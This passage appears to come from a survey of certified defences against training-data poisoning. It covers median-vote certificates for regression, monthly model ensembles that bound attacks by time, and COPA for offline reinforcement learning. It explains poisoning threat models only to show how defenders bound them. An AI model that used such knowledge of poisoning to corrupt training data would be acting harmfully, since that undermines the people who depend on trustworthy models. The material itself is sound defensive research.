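Models that predict a number, such as a house price, rarely agree exactly, so the defender cannot count identical votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the median prediction and certify that it stays within an acceptable range. Suppose 21 models value a house that sold for $200,000, and any prediction from $170,000 to $230,000 is acceptable. The median is at least $170,000 as long as 11 models predict at least that much. If 15 do, an attacker must push five below $170,000 to move the median out of range, so the lower limit holds even if the attacker changes four models.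 The defender repeats the count for the upper limit and takes the smaller result.

This works whether the data is divided among the models by sample or by feature. Dividing by feature, Hammoudeh and Lowd predicted house prices in Ames, Iowa, to within 15% for 65.5% of the test houses, with a median radius of three features out of 352. The choice of range matters as much as the number of models, because a wider range makes a large radius easier to certify but the guarantee less informative.

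### Splitting by date

An attacker who can easily open new accounts or publish new web pages may have no practical limit on the number of poisoned samples. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi instead assume a limit on the attacker's time. They train one model on each month's data and let the most recent models vote. An attack that started three months ago can affect only the last three models, however many samples it added. The method requires dates that the attacker cannot falsify, such as the time when the developer first collected each sample.

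The test used 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, and the models had to predict each headline's section. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of predictions had certificates against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months at any point in the two years. The second guarantee covers shorter attacks because the attacker can choose the most damaging months.

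News changes over time, so older models are less accurate, and adding more of them slightly lowers clean accuracy. The method requires little extra training if a developer already retrains every month, because the old models remain usable. When each model uses a single month of data, a poisoned sample can affect only one vote, so the ensemble also has an ordinary DPA certificate.

### Learning to act from recorded data

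In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recordings of earlier behaviour. *COPA*, a framework from 2022, trains separate policies on disjoint groups of recordings and combines their choices, so a poisoned recording affects only one policy. As with text, an early change affects everything that follows, because a different action leads to a different situation, which changes the next vote.

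A certificate for one action guarantees little about the outcome of a whole task. *COPA* (2022) provides two guarantees for each of its three ways of combining the policies. One is the amount of poisoning that cannot change the action in a particular situation. The other is a lower bound on the total reward the program will collect under an attack of a given size. The bound on reward is often more useful, since a poisoned policy may take a different route and still complete the task.
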